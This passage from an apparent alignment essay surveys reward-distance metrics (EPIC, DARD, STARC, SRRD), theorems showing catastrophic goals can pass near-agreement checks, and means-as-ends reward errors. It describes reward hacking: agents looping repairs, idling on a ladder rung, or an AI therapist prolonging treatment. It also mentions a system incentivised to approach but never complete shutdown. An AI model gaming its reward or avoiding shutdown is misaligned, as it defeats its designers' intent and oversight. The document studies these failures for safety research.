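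He isn't sure that near misses are worse than wide ones overall. A paperclip maximizer might simulate animals in agony whenever that was useful for its work, and nothing in its goal would prevent this. The system in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough of human values to avoid the worst kinds of pain. Other near-miss systems might misunderstand consciousness so badly that they created very few minds that could suffer.

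## Whether a distance between reward functions can predict the outcome

Wentworth wanted to know under which measures of distance a small error in a goal loses a lot of value. That question has some exact answers when both goals are reward functions. Researchers have built several measures that compare two reward functions without training a system on either. They want the measured distance to give an upper bound on the regret from optimizing one reward when the designers intended the other.

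Subtracting one reward function from another and measuring the size of the difference doesn't reliably predict whether they lead to the same behavior. In a small world, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows). Suppose an agent earns 1 for submitting a correct program and 0 for submitting a broken one. Multiplying both rewards by 100 moves the list a distance of 99 but changes no choice. Changing the rewards from 0.001 and 0 to −0.001 and 0 moves the list only 0.002, but the new rewards favor the broken program. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) describe both failures in *STARC*. Rescaling the rewards can make the first distance as large as you like, and the second as small, without changing which program is favored.

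### Changes that leave every choice the same

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is better. *Potential shaping* doesn't either, though it is much harder to spot. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In effect, the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. For example, if a half-finished program has a potential of 5, every other state has 0, and γ is 0.9, the agent gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it reaches the half-finished program. One step later it loses 5, which counts as 4.5 because of the delay, so the two cancel. Over a long run, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which no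 policy can change.

Designers use shaping to give an agent earlier feedback. A bonus for reaching a half-finished state is riskier if the agent does not lose it on leaving, because the agent may enter and leave the state repeatedly to collect it. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that any added term other than potential shaping will, for some reward and some environment, replace all the best policies with different ones.

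A useful distance should therefore be zero between rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping. This makes it a *pseudometric*, a distance that can be zero between different things. It follows the other usual rules for distances. For example, going through a third point is never shorter than going direct.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, which takes two steps. The first converts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of that reward:

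C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E stands for an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. The formula takes the original reward, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. The formula's last term is a constant. A high potential at s lowers the reward for this move out of s, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the effect. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

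The second step compares the two canonical rewards on transitions drawn from a *coverage distribution*, which the person doing the comparison chooses. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards on those transitions, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 no longer changes the distance.

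Suppose a program is either broken or working, and at each step an agent chooses whether it will be broken or working next. The designers intend a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a working program. The discount factor is 0.5. The second column of rewards adds shaping, with a potential of 4 for the working state. The third column rewards only repairs.

| Transition | Intended | Intended, with shaping | Repairs only |
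|---|---|---|---|
| Stays broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken to working | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Working to broken | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Stays working | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The shaped reward leads to exactly the same choices as the intended reward, even though it seems to punish an agent for leaving a working program alone. The repairs-only reward is wrong in just one entry, but an agent that optimizes it will break the program every other step to repair it again. Starting from a broken program, that agent collects about 1.33 of a possible 2 in intended reward, so its regret is about 0.67.

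| Distance from the intended reward | With shaping | Repairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain numerical distance | 4.90 | 1.00 |
| Correlation without the canonical form | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| EPIC, all four transitions equally likely | 0 | 0.53 |

Plain distance gets the order backwards, and correlation alone barely separates a harmless change from a harmful one. EPIC separates them clearly.

### The regret bound and what K measures

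Gleave and colleagues prove that if a system follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the intended reward R, then

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ (1 − γ)⁻¹ D.

‖R‖ is the overall size of the intended reward, and (1 − γ)⁻¹ is roughly the number of steps that count. For any transition at any time step, K must be at least the probability that the best policy for either reward makes that transition, divided by the probability that the coverage distribution samples it. If the coverage distribution samples a transition once in a million draws and one of these policies always makes it at a given step, K is at least a million.

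Strong optimization affects the bound through K. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce the persuasive false report from the earlier example, but an approval-seeker that can write it always will. The EPIC distance between approval and benefit could therefore be tiny on ordinary reports while K is large enough to make the bound useless. Limited search keeps K smaller, because picking the best of N answers can make any one answer at most N times as likely as before, whereas full optimization can make a one-in-a-million answer certain.

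The bound is also loose. In the broken-program example, K is 4 and the bound is more than 40, although regret can be at most 2. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require a distance of about 0.001 or less. The theorem does establish that regret goes to zero as the distance does, provided the coverage distribution samples everything an optimized policy might do.

Distances too large for the bound to be informative can still help predict outcomes in practice. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by several methods in a simulated maze and then trained policies on each. Two of the rewards, learned from reward labels and from comparisons between paths, were within 0.07 of the true reward when a random policy supplied the coverage. Their policies scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two others, learned from demonstrations, were at distances of 0.57 and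 0.78, and their policies scored −27 and −31. The gap remained large when the researchers moved the wall in the maze.

The method that learned from demonstrations also trained a policy alongside each reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1. Someone who checked only how those policies behaved would have approved both rewards, even though new policies trained on the same rewards performed badly.

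Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, called Mirage, to defeat their own measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more than the real goal does. With coverage from an expert that heads straight for the goal, the estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, as small as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. With coverage from random wandering, it was 0.017. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored about −30. Only a mixture of expert and random movement, which got around the wall and then strayed from the goal, gave a large distance, 0.397. The researchers knew where they had put the flaw, but nobody knows which mixture would reach any flaws in a reward learned from data.

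### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form is designed not to depend on how the environment works. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a small grid that favor the same route if every move succeeds, but different routes if the agent sometimes slips toward a cliff. A test without slipping would have found no difference between the two rewards, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27.

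The formula draws the two states of a transition independently, so it includes moves that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function has had no training on such a move and may give it any value. These errors enter the averages used to calculate the distance.

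Their alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps EPIC's two steps but draws next states from a model of the environment. To canonicalize a move from s to s′, it uses the states the agent could go to from s and from s′. One term still pairs states that may not follow each other, though they are close together.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The distances below use transitions generated by random actions.

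| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Score of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC places the worse reward closer to the true reward. DARD gets the order right, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are too similar to predict that one policy will score less than half as much as the other. In a second task, where an agent avoids bouncing balls, a policy trained on a reward learned from labels did as well as one trained on a shaped version of the true reward. The learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.690 under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD.

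DARD relies on the environment staying much the same after training, so it lacks EPIC's protection against changes such as a slippery floor. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighboring transitions all have nearly equal rewards, because it then mostly measures noise. They also did not prove a regret bound for it.

### Tracking the worst case

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when regret must be small. They fix an environment and treat two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, not just if they share a best one. This happens when the rewards differ only by scaling, shaping and redistributing reward among an action's possible results without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, giving each result a reward of 1 is equivalent to giving one a reward of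 0 and the other a reward of 2.

Their STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison) have three steps:

1. Canonicalize. Convert each reward to a standard version, the same for every reward that differs from it only by shaping or by moving reward among an action's results.
2. Normalize. Divide the result by its size, which removes scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step uses V(s), the total reward that some fixed policy can expect from state s onward. The policy can be one that acts at random. The canonical reward is

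c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ now follows the environment's real probabilities, so impossible moves have no effect. In the example of the broken program every move is possible, and the STARC distance with ordinary Euclidean lengths is simply twice EPIC's, or 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The reason this should work is geometric. A policy can be summarized by how often it makes each transition, with later steps counting for less. Its value is the sum of those frequencies, each weighted by the reward for that transition. Each reward function therefore points in some direction through the space of behaviors that the environment allows. If two reward functions point in nearly the same direction, moving in one direction also moves in the other. STARC metrics essentially measure the angle between them.

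Skalse and colleagues prove two properties. Write J(π) for the total intended reward of a policy π, and call the difference between the best and worst possible totals the range. A metric d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × range × d.

It is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that the loss is at least L × range × d for some pair of policies of this kind. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and completeness means that a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible.

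These losses cover any change of policy that doesn't lower the learned reward, even if the new policy isn't the best one under that reward. In the broken-program example, one agent repairs the program and then keeps it working. Another repairs a broken program only two times in three and always breaks a working one. Both score exactly 1 under the repairs-only reward, but under the intended reward the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. An agent could therefore lose 1, half the range, without scoring any lower on its learned reward. That is more than the 0.67 it loses at the learned reward's optimum.

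Any two metrics with both properties are the same up to constants, and the reason is short. Let W be the worst loss as a share of the range. Then

L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d.

Another metric d′ has its own constants L′ and U′, so d ≤ W/L ≤ (U′/L) × d′. The same argument bounds d′ by a multiple of d, so if either distance approaches zero, the other does too. For instance, if L were 0.5 and U were 2, a distance of 0.1 would put the worst loss between 5% and 20% of the range. The theorems establish that such constants exist in each environment, but not that L and U are close together.

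EPIC has neither property in this sense. Suppose the coverage distribution includes impossible moves, and two reward functions assign the same enormous rewards to those moves but opposite small rewards to the possible ones. The functions can be nearly perfectly correlated even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it is relative to the size of the whole reward function, which is enormous here. Skalse and colleagues argue, I think rightly, that the loss should be compared with what an agent could actually gain or lose.

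Wentworth's question then has a formal answer for finite environments. Value is not fragile under a STARC metric, because the metric takes account of every policy the environment permits, including ones nobody has thought of. A small error by this measure does little harm, but making the error small is difficult. If an assistant can write the persuasive false report, for example, approval may be far from benefit, however similar the two are on ordinary reports.

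### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated worlds with 32 states and 4 actions. They computed the regret between the best policies for each pair and correlated it with each distance. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric that measured size and distance in the same way. Measuring them differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. A poor choice of how to measure them lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052, so this choice can matter more than the choice of canonical form.

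A correlation of 0.856 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. Some of this is unavoidable, because the theorems are about the worst pair of policies, while the test used the best policy for each reward. Two very different rewards can share a best policy, as in the three-state example at the start. The test worlds were also small enough to calculate everything exactly.

In larger worlds, the distances have to be estimated from samples. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance between the true reward and four others in a version of the robot-arm task. The four estimated distances were in the order they expected, but were not the sizes they expected.

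| Reward compared with the true one | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0 | 0.90 |
| Adds a second, less valuable target | Not known | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 if unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The exact values for the random and negated rewards follow from the geometry. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated estimates to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute differences, and point out that the estimates still rank the rewards correctly. But the theorems are about distances near zero, and an estimator that returns 0.90 for two equivalent rewards can't show that a distance is near zero.

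### When most transitions are missing

Sampling also causes errors in EPIC and DARD. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider a grid of 100 cells in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. The grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that can only step to a neighboring cell can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages assume a reward for every pair. When rewards are missing, EPIC divides its sums by more than the number of terms in them, so the potentials no longer cancel.

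In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues applied random shaping 1,000 times and calculated the canonical reward for one transition each time, which should always have given the same value. The standard deviation of these values was zero when the sample included every transition, but it rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

In their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonical form. They take these averages over states that follow one another in the sample, chosen so that the leftover potentials cancel. They prove that the leftover shaping, relative to an upper limit on the canonical reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that the samples contain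 almost all of the transitions that follow the environment's ordinary course. Because these are upper limits, SRRD may not have the smallest error in every case.

In experiments on a 20 × 20 grid, the researchers used samples to estimate the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it, which should be zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer samples than the other two. When the agent could move only to neighboring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of the conceivable transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as a baseline that did not remove shaping.

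Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of behavior, by matching its reward to rewards from known agents. In the video game StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD identified the agent 76.5% of the time and EPIC 67.4%. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. These results are good evidence that SRRD recognizes related rewards from incomplete data, but weaker evidence about outcomes, because matching a reward to its agent doesn't measure how much anyone would lose by optimizing it. Nyanhongo and colleagues do prove that regret goes to zero as the exact SRRD distance does, but a sample with missing transitions gives only an estimate of that distance.

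They left STARC out of these comparisons because of the computation it requires. Calculating V means evaluating a policy, which in a large environment requires training a network, and comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that sort of work. Skalse and colleagues consider their metrics easy to compute, since the policy can be any fixed one and never has to improve. Both descriptions are fair, but a designer with only a fixed set of recorded transitions may have no practical way to use STARC.

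### Recent uses, and faults in the reference rewards

Researchers now use EPIC to develop rewards as well as to check them. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to vision-language reward models, which judge a robot's progress from images. Fine-tuning brought the models closer to the true reward in every environment tested, and policies trained on them also came much closer in performance to policies trained on the true reward. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward to minimize its EPIC distance directly. This training can only correct errors on the transitions in its data, so a flaw like Mirage's could remain.

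EPIC can also measure how much a reward changes from one draft to the next. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, then revises it after seeing how a policy trained on it behaves. Each simulated task had a reference reward that the language model never saw. Later rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this happened because most revisions only adjusted the weights of existing terms, and they cite an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

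A reward can be far from the reference and still teach the task well. For example, a designer who wants a robot to grasp an object might reward it for moving its gripper closer, touching the object and lifting it, while judging it only on whether it picks the object up. These extra rewards need not be potential shaping, so they can add to the EPIC distance while making learning easier. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits only how bad the result can be. It also concerns optimal policies, and real training often stops well short of them.

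A short distance from the reference doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because the reference rewards had faults that even an exact match would share. Two of the researchers rated how natural the trained policies looked in video clips. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backward or rock in place earned about as much. In a care task, a high-scoring policy pressed on a simulated patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

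### What the metrics need as input

All of these distances compare one reward with another, so measuring the error in a learned goal requires the intended one. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend them for cases where a dataset contains the true rewards, which is rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a carefully built stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish that the stand-in is that close.

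They also suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards, since a reward that several methods arrive at independently is more likely to be right. This works less well if the methods share a source of error. For example, ten rewards learned from human approval might all be close to one another but equally far from a reward that measures actual benefit.

Calculating a STARC distance also requires information about the environment. Skalse and colleagues don't see this as a serious limitation, because anyone who can sample from the environment where the system will operate can calculate the distance there. That is reasonable for a robot arm, but less so for a capable system that may find options its designers never sampled, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Wentworth worry about.

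For language models, the closest equivalent so far compares *reward models*, the networks that score answers during training. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), several reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Their scores differed widely in scale and range, so the paper compared them using Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on how two models rank the answers. Shaping matters less here than in a maze, because each model gives one score to a finished answer. The paper also found that reward models seem to inherit odd biases from the language models they are built on, which is another reason to distrust clusters.

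Rank correlation is a poor guide to which answers strong optimization would select. Suppose two reward models rank 100 answers identically, except that the second moves the first one's worst answer to the top. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs change order, so τ is 0.96. But a system that picks the second model's top answer picks the one that the first model rates lowest. EPIC and STARC have theorems that connect distance to regret, but τ has none. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention distances for language-model rewards, perhaps with separate criteria for bias, safety and reasoning, as future research.

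A reward model is also not the learned goal of the language model trained on it. Researchers can query a reward model for a score, but a trained language model outputs only text, so they would have to infer a reward function from its behavior, using inverse reinforcement learning, before computing a distance. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that several reward functions typically fit the same policy. The inference also depends on an assumption, which may be wrong, about how the agent's behavior relates to its reward.

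If a tester always gives the agent a broken program and stops watching once the program works, an agent with the intended goal and one whose only goal is to make repairs will behave identically. The EPIC distance between their rewards is 0.53, but the tester can't tell which reward the agent has, and so doesn't know which one to enter in the distance calculation.

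## Whether a goal can pass almost every check and still be disastrous

Designers who can't tell exactly which goal a system has can still require the goal to pass a check, such as agreeing with the intended goal on 99.9% of sampled cases. Cross and colleagues prove that three such checks guarantee little. In their model, researchers train an agent, confirm that its goal passes the check, and then let the agent optimize the world. The theorems show when a disastrous goal could also have passed the check.

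### Optimizers and catastrophes

Cross and colleagues describe an *optimizer* only by its effects, so that the description covers many kinds of agent. An optimizer has a starting probability for each state of the world, a target (the agent's goal) and a power k. With no power, the probabilities don't change, and as power increases, the target's expected score never falls. With unlimited power, nearly all the probability ends up on states that score as close as you like to the target's maximum.

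One optimizer, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the goal's score for that state, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A cruder optimizer jumps straight to a state with the highest score.

A learned goal is *catastrophic* if unlimited optimization pushes expected human value down to the value of the worst state, for every optimizer and every set of starting probabilities. A goal that ranks the best and worst states joint first doesn't count, because some optimizers would end up at the best one. Cross and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which optimization only has to push human value down to some level η or below.

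### One wrong value in four

The simplest check applies to a world with a finite number of states, where a goal gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agent's goal passes if it differs from the human's goal on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction, where an agent controls a switch for each train.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
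|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal is wrong about one of the four states, so it passes any check that allows disagreement on a quarter of them. If all four states start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimizer has the following effect.

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value under the intended goal |
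|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

A weak optimizer does little worse than no optimizer, but a strong one almost always crashes the trains. Wentworth's 2e bound does not usefully limit the loss here, because the agent's error about the crash is as large as the scale allows.

The same trick works for any human values that vary and rate no state as perfect. Raising the worst state's value to 1 makes it the highest-rated state while leaving every other value unchanged. A catastrophic goal can therefore pass any check that allows a single disagreement, and only a check that requires the two goals to be identical would exclude it. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so one wrong value is an error rate below one in a million. A tester who tried 10,000 settings at random would have about a 1% chance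 of finding it.

The result is less worrying if people rate many states as perfect. Raising the worst state to 1 then only ties it with the perfect ones, so a catastrophic goal must also lower every perfect state. In a world of 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, this takes 101 errors instead of one, provided that people's values have at least three different levels. But a goal with one error could still lead to the worst state if the optimizer broke the tie in that state's favor. The protection also depends on values being capped at 1. If the agent could value the worst state at 2, one error would again be enough.

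A railway engineer would check the switch setting that causes a crash first, rather than only testing settings at random, and would find the error immediately. Checking the worst states first works well when people know which states are terrible and can find out how the agent's goal scores them, but it works less well when states differ only gradually from one another.

### The thin spike

In the second model, the state of the world is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, which could stand for the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Values change continuously from state to state and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The check now has a tolerance, so the agent's goal passes if the chance that a sampled state's value under that goal differs from its value under human values by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for any human values, and however small α and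 β are, some catastrophic goal passes.

An example in one dimension shows how the construction works. Suppose that a state is a number x between 0 and 1 and that its human value is also x, so 0 is the worst state. The check samples states uniformly and allows differences of more than 0.1 on fewer than 0.1% of them. To build a catastrophic goal that passes:

1. Start with the human values, but raise everything below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower everything above 0.95 to 0.95. No value changes by more than 0.05.
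2. Add a spike at the worst state, x = 0, that rises to 1 and comes back down by x = 0.0003.
3. Add a dip to 0 at x = 0.5, reaching 0.0003 to either side, so that the goal still uses the whole scale.

The goal passes because it differs from human value by more than 0.1 only inside the spike and the dip, which together cover 0.09% of the states. Yet the goal is highest at x = 0, where human value is zero. If the designers tighten the check to a tolerance of 0.01 on all but one state in a million, a goal with a spike a thousand times thinner and gentler trimming in the first step still passes.

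Checking the worst state directly doesn't help much. If a tester always includes that state, the spike can't be exactly there, but it can be at a nearby state that is almost as bad.

A thin spike is also hard for the agent to land on. In this example, about one random state in 63,000 scores above 0.95. An agent that took the best of 1,000 random states would land on the spike less than 2% of the time, and would otherwise almost always choose a state worth at least 0.95. An agent that took the best of a million would nearly always land on the spike. So the check may be good enough for weak random search, but an agent that could work out where its goal peaks would need far fewer tries.

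A limit on the error at *every* state would rule out the spike. But such a limit seems infeasible to guarantee, because a change in a tiny region can drastically alter the largest error while leaving the error at almost every sampled state the same.

### Valuing everything in the wrong proportions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that leave out an attribute people value. Neth points out that a proxy can instead include every attribute in a simpler form. For example, true value might be a weighted sum of two attributes, but someone who doesn't know the weights might add the two without weighting them.

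Cross and colleagues turn this into a third check. The agent's goal passes if it increases with every attribute that people value, even if it trades them off at different rates than people do. They assume that the attributes are bounded, and their result depends on the *frontier*, the feasible states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. A passing goal always leads to the frontier, but for any state on the frontier, some passing goal ranks that state above all others. The outcome can therefore be as bad as the worst state on the frontier.

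Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. It could still sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. With invented numbers, let satisfaction a and meals b be at least zero, with a² + b² ≤ 100, and let the owner's value be 2a + b.

| Agent's goal | Satisfaction | Meals | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (intended) | 8.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
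| 1.9a + 1.1b | 8.7 | 5.0 | 22.3 |
| a + 2b | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| a + 1000b | 0.01 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The last goal loses more than half the value, and no goal that passes the check can do worse here, because the lowest value on the frontier is 10. A total loss requires a feasible state that, compared with any other feasible state, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. Cross and colleagues describe feasible regions with such a state as possible but not very natural.

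The table also gives some support to the expectation that near goals give near outcomes. The third check is loose because it accepts any weights above zero, but the goal in the second row has nearly the right weights as well as the right attributes, and the owner loses only about 0.04. If each weight is off by at most 0.1 and neither attribute exceeds 10, the goal's score is off by at most 2 at any state, so by Wentworth's bound the loss can't exceed 4. This reassurance depends on the system measuring the attributes correctly, which it fails to do when it mistakes approval for benefit.

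### How likely a disastrous goal is

The three theorems show that disastrous goals can pass, but not that training tends to produce them. Cross and colleagues call their spiked goal "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural goals would serve people well under a strict check.

The railway and spike goals are also not conceptually close to the intended ones. Nobody would call "keep the trains moving, but a crash is best of all" nearly the same goal as "keep the trains moving". The proofs show that agreement on almost every state doesn't guarantee a good outcome, which matters because sampled agreement is the kind of evidence designers usually have. The proofs are weaker evidence about conceptually close goals. The restaurant agent is a fairer test of those, and its outcome depends on how far its weights are from the intended ones.

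Estimating the chance of disaster would require knowing how likely training is to produce each goal. Networks seem to favor simple functions, but a follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, explains why giving simpler goals (those with shorter programs) a higher probability doesn't determine the chance of disaster. The length of a program depends on the programming language. For example, a language could run an ordinary program only after ten zeros and output one particular catastrophic goal after any other opening. If programs are random strings of bits, that goal has a probability of at least 1,023 in 1,024. A language that favored a harmless goal in the same way would make catastrophe extremely unlikely.

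A useful estimate would need a language that reflects what is easy to learn in real training, and choosing one is difficult. One reader of the post also doubted that learned goals would be simple, since they might absorb a lot of detail from the training data. For now, the theorems are consistent both with catastrophic goals being common and with them almost never occurring.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

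Some damaging errors arise from ordinary training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may dislike vegetables and be eating them for her health. If the assistant concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

An environment with only three states shows how much damage this kind of mistake can do. An agent starts in a common state, from which it can move to a means state and then to an end state. At each step it can move or stay.

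- From the common state, moving succeeds only with a small probability ε. Otherwise the agent remains there.
- From the means, moving always leads to the end, and staying keeps the agent where it is.
- From the end, the agent always returns to the common state.

The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the means, and a large number M at the end. Designers want the highest average reward per step. Suppose M is 100, ε is 0.01, and the learned reward matches the true reward except at the means, where it is 5 instead of −1.

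An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. Each cycle of 102 steps earns a true reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. This matches the formula that Marklund and colleagues derive from the transition probabilities, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.99/1.02. Under the learned reward, the same cycle earns 105, or 1.03 per step. But staying at the means earns 5 per step, so an agent that maximizes the learned reward stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

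The outcome depends heavily on ε. If ε is 1/15, a cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns the agent 6.18 per step under the learned reward. That is more than the 5 per step it would get by staying, so it keeps cycling and does exactly what its designers wanted. The same error is harmless if the average wait in the common state is below 19 steps and as bad as possible if the wait is longer.

Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by how much of a state's *value*, the future reward a person expects from it, is mixed into the learned reward along with the state's own reward. In the example with ε at 0.01, a mixture of 5% value and 95% reward gives the means a score of about 3.9, and any share of value above roughly 2% is enough to trap the agent. They prove that however small the share of value is, the agent gets the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

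The environment causes this failure because the agent can't visit the highly rewarded state often but can stay as long as it likes in a state with poor reward and high value. Potential shaping would prevent the failure, because an agent that stayed in the second state would lose the bonus as fast as it received it.

This example is better evidence about conceptual closeness than the spike is. "Reward success, and reward progress toward it a little" sounds like a sensible version of "reward success". Across the three states, the true reward has a correlation of 0.999 with the learned reward that gives 5 at the means. The STARC theorems don't rule out this case, because they don't limit how large the constant linking distance to loss can be in a given environment.

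Common methods of learning rewards from people can produce this mistake. A person compares two short clips of behavior and prefers the one that leaves the agent better placed, but the method assumes the person counted only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons of single steps, the method learns value instead of reward. In the example with ε at 0.01, the means would score about 97 and the end about 99, relative to the common state. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of value and reward.

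Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the learned reward was already high near the top of the ladder. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

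Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for gradually longer periods. An AI system that had learned to value the one-minute successes might have patients repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. The researchers acknowledge that a provider would notice and fix this fault, though another might take its place. More worryingly, a system that earned reward for steps toward being shut down would have an incentive to keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

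These last cases are hypothetical, and the theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state environment. Real learned rewards probably aren't exact mixtures of reward and value. But unlike the spike construction, the theorem about learning from comparisons gives a reason to expect errors in a particular direction.

### Training against the worst case

Designers can also try to make the rare cases that expose a wrong goal more common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose simulated mouse learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese, tested one way to do this. A second program, the adversary, looks for training mazes where the agent's regret (the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets) is highest. For a mouse that heads for the corner, those are mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so it gets more of them the more it ignores the cheese.

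In theory, this solves the problem, even when mazes with the cheese elsewhere are very rare. Suppose that training to minimize worst-case regret stops within 0.05 of the lowest possible value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the agent's regret is then at most 0.05 under any mixture of the mazes. This is because the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If the adversary falls slightly short of finding the worst mixture, the bound rises by the same amount.

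The experiments were encouraging but less clear-cut. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when the cheese was outside the corner in 1% of mazes, and some needed even less. Ordinary training needed 10%. The most advanced version edited promising mazes to make new ones and calculated regret exactly. It did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

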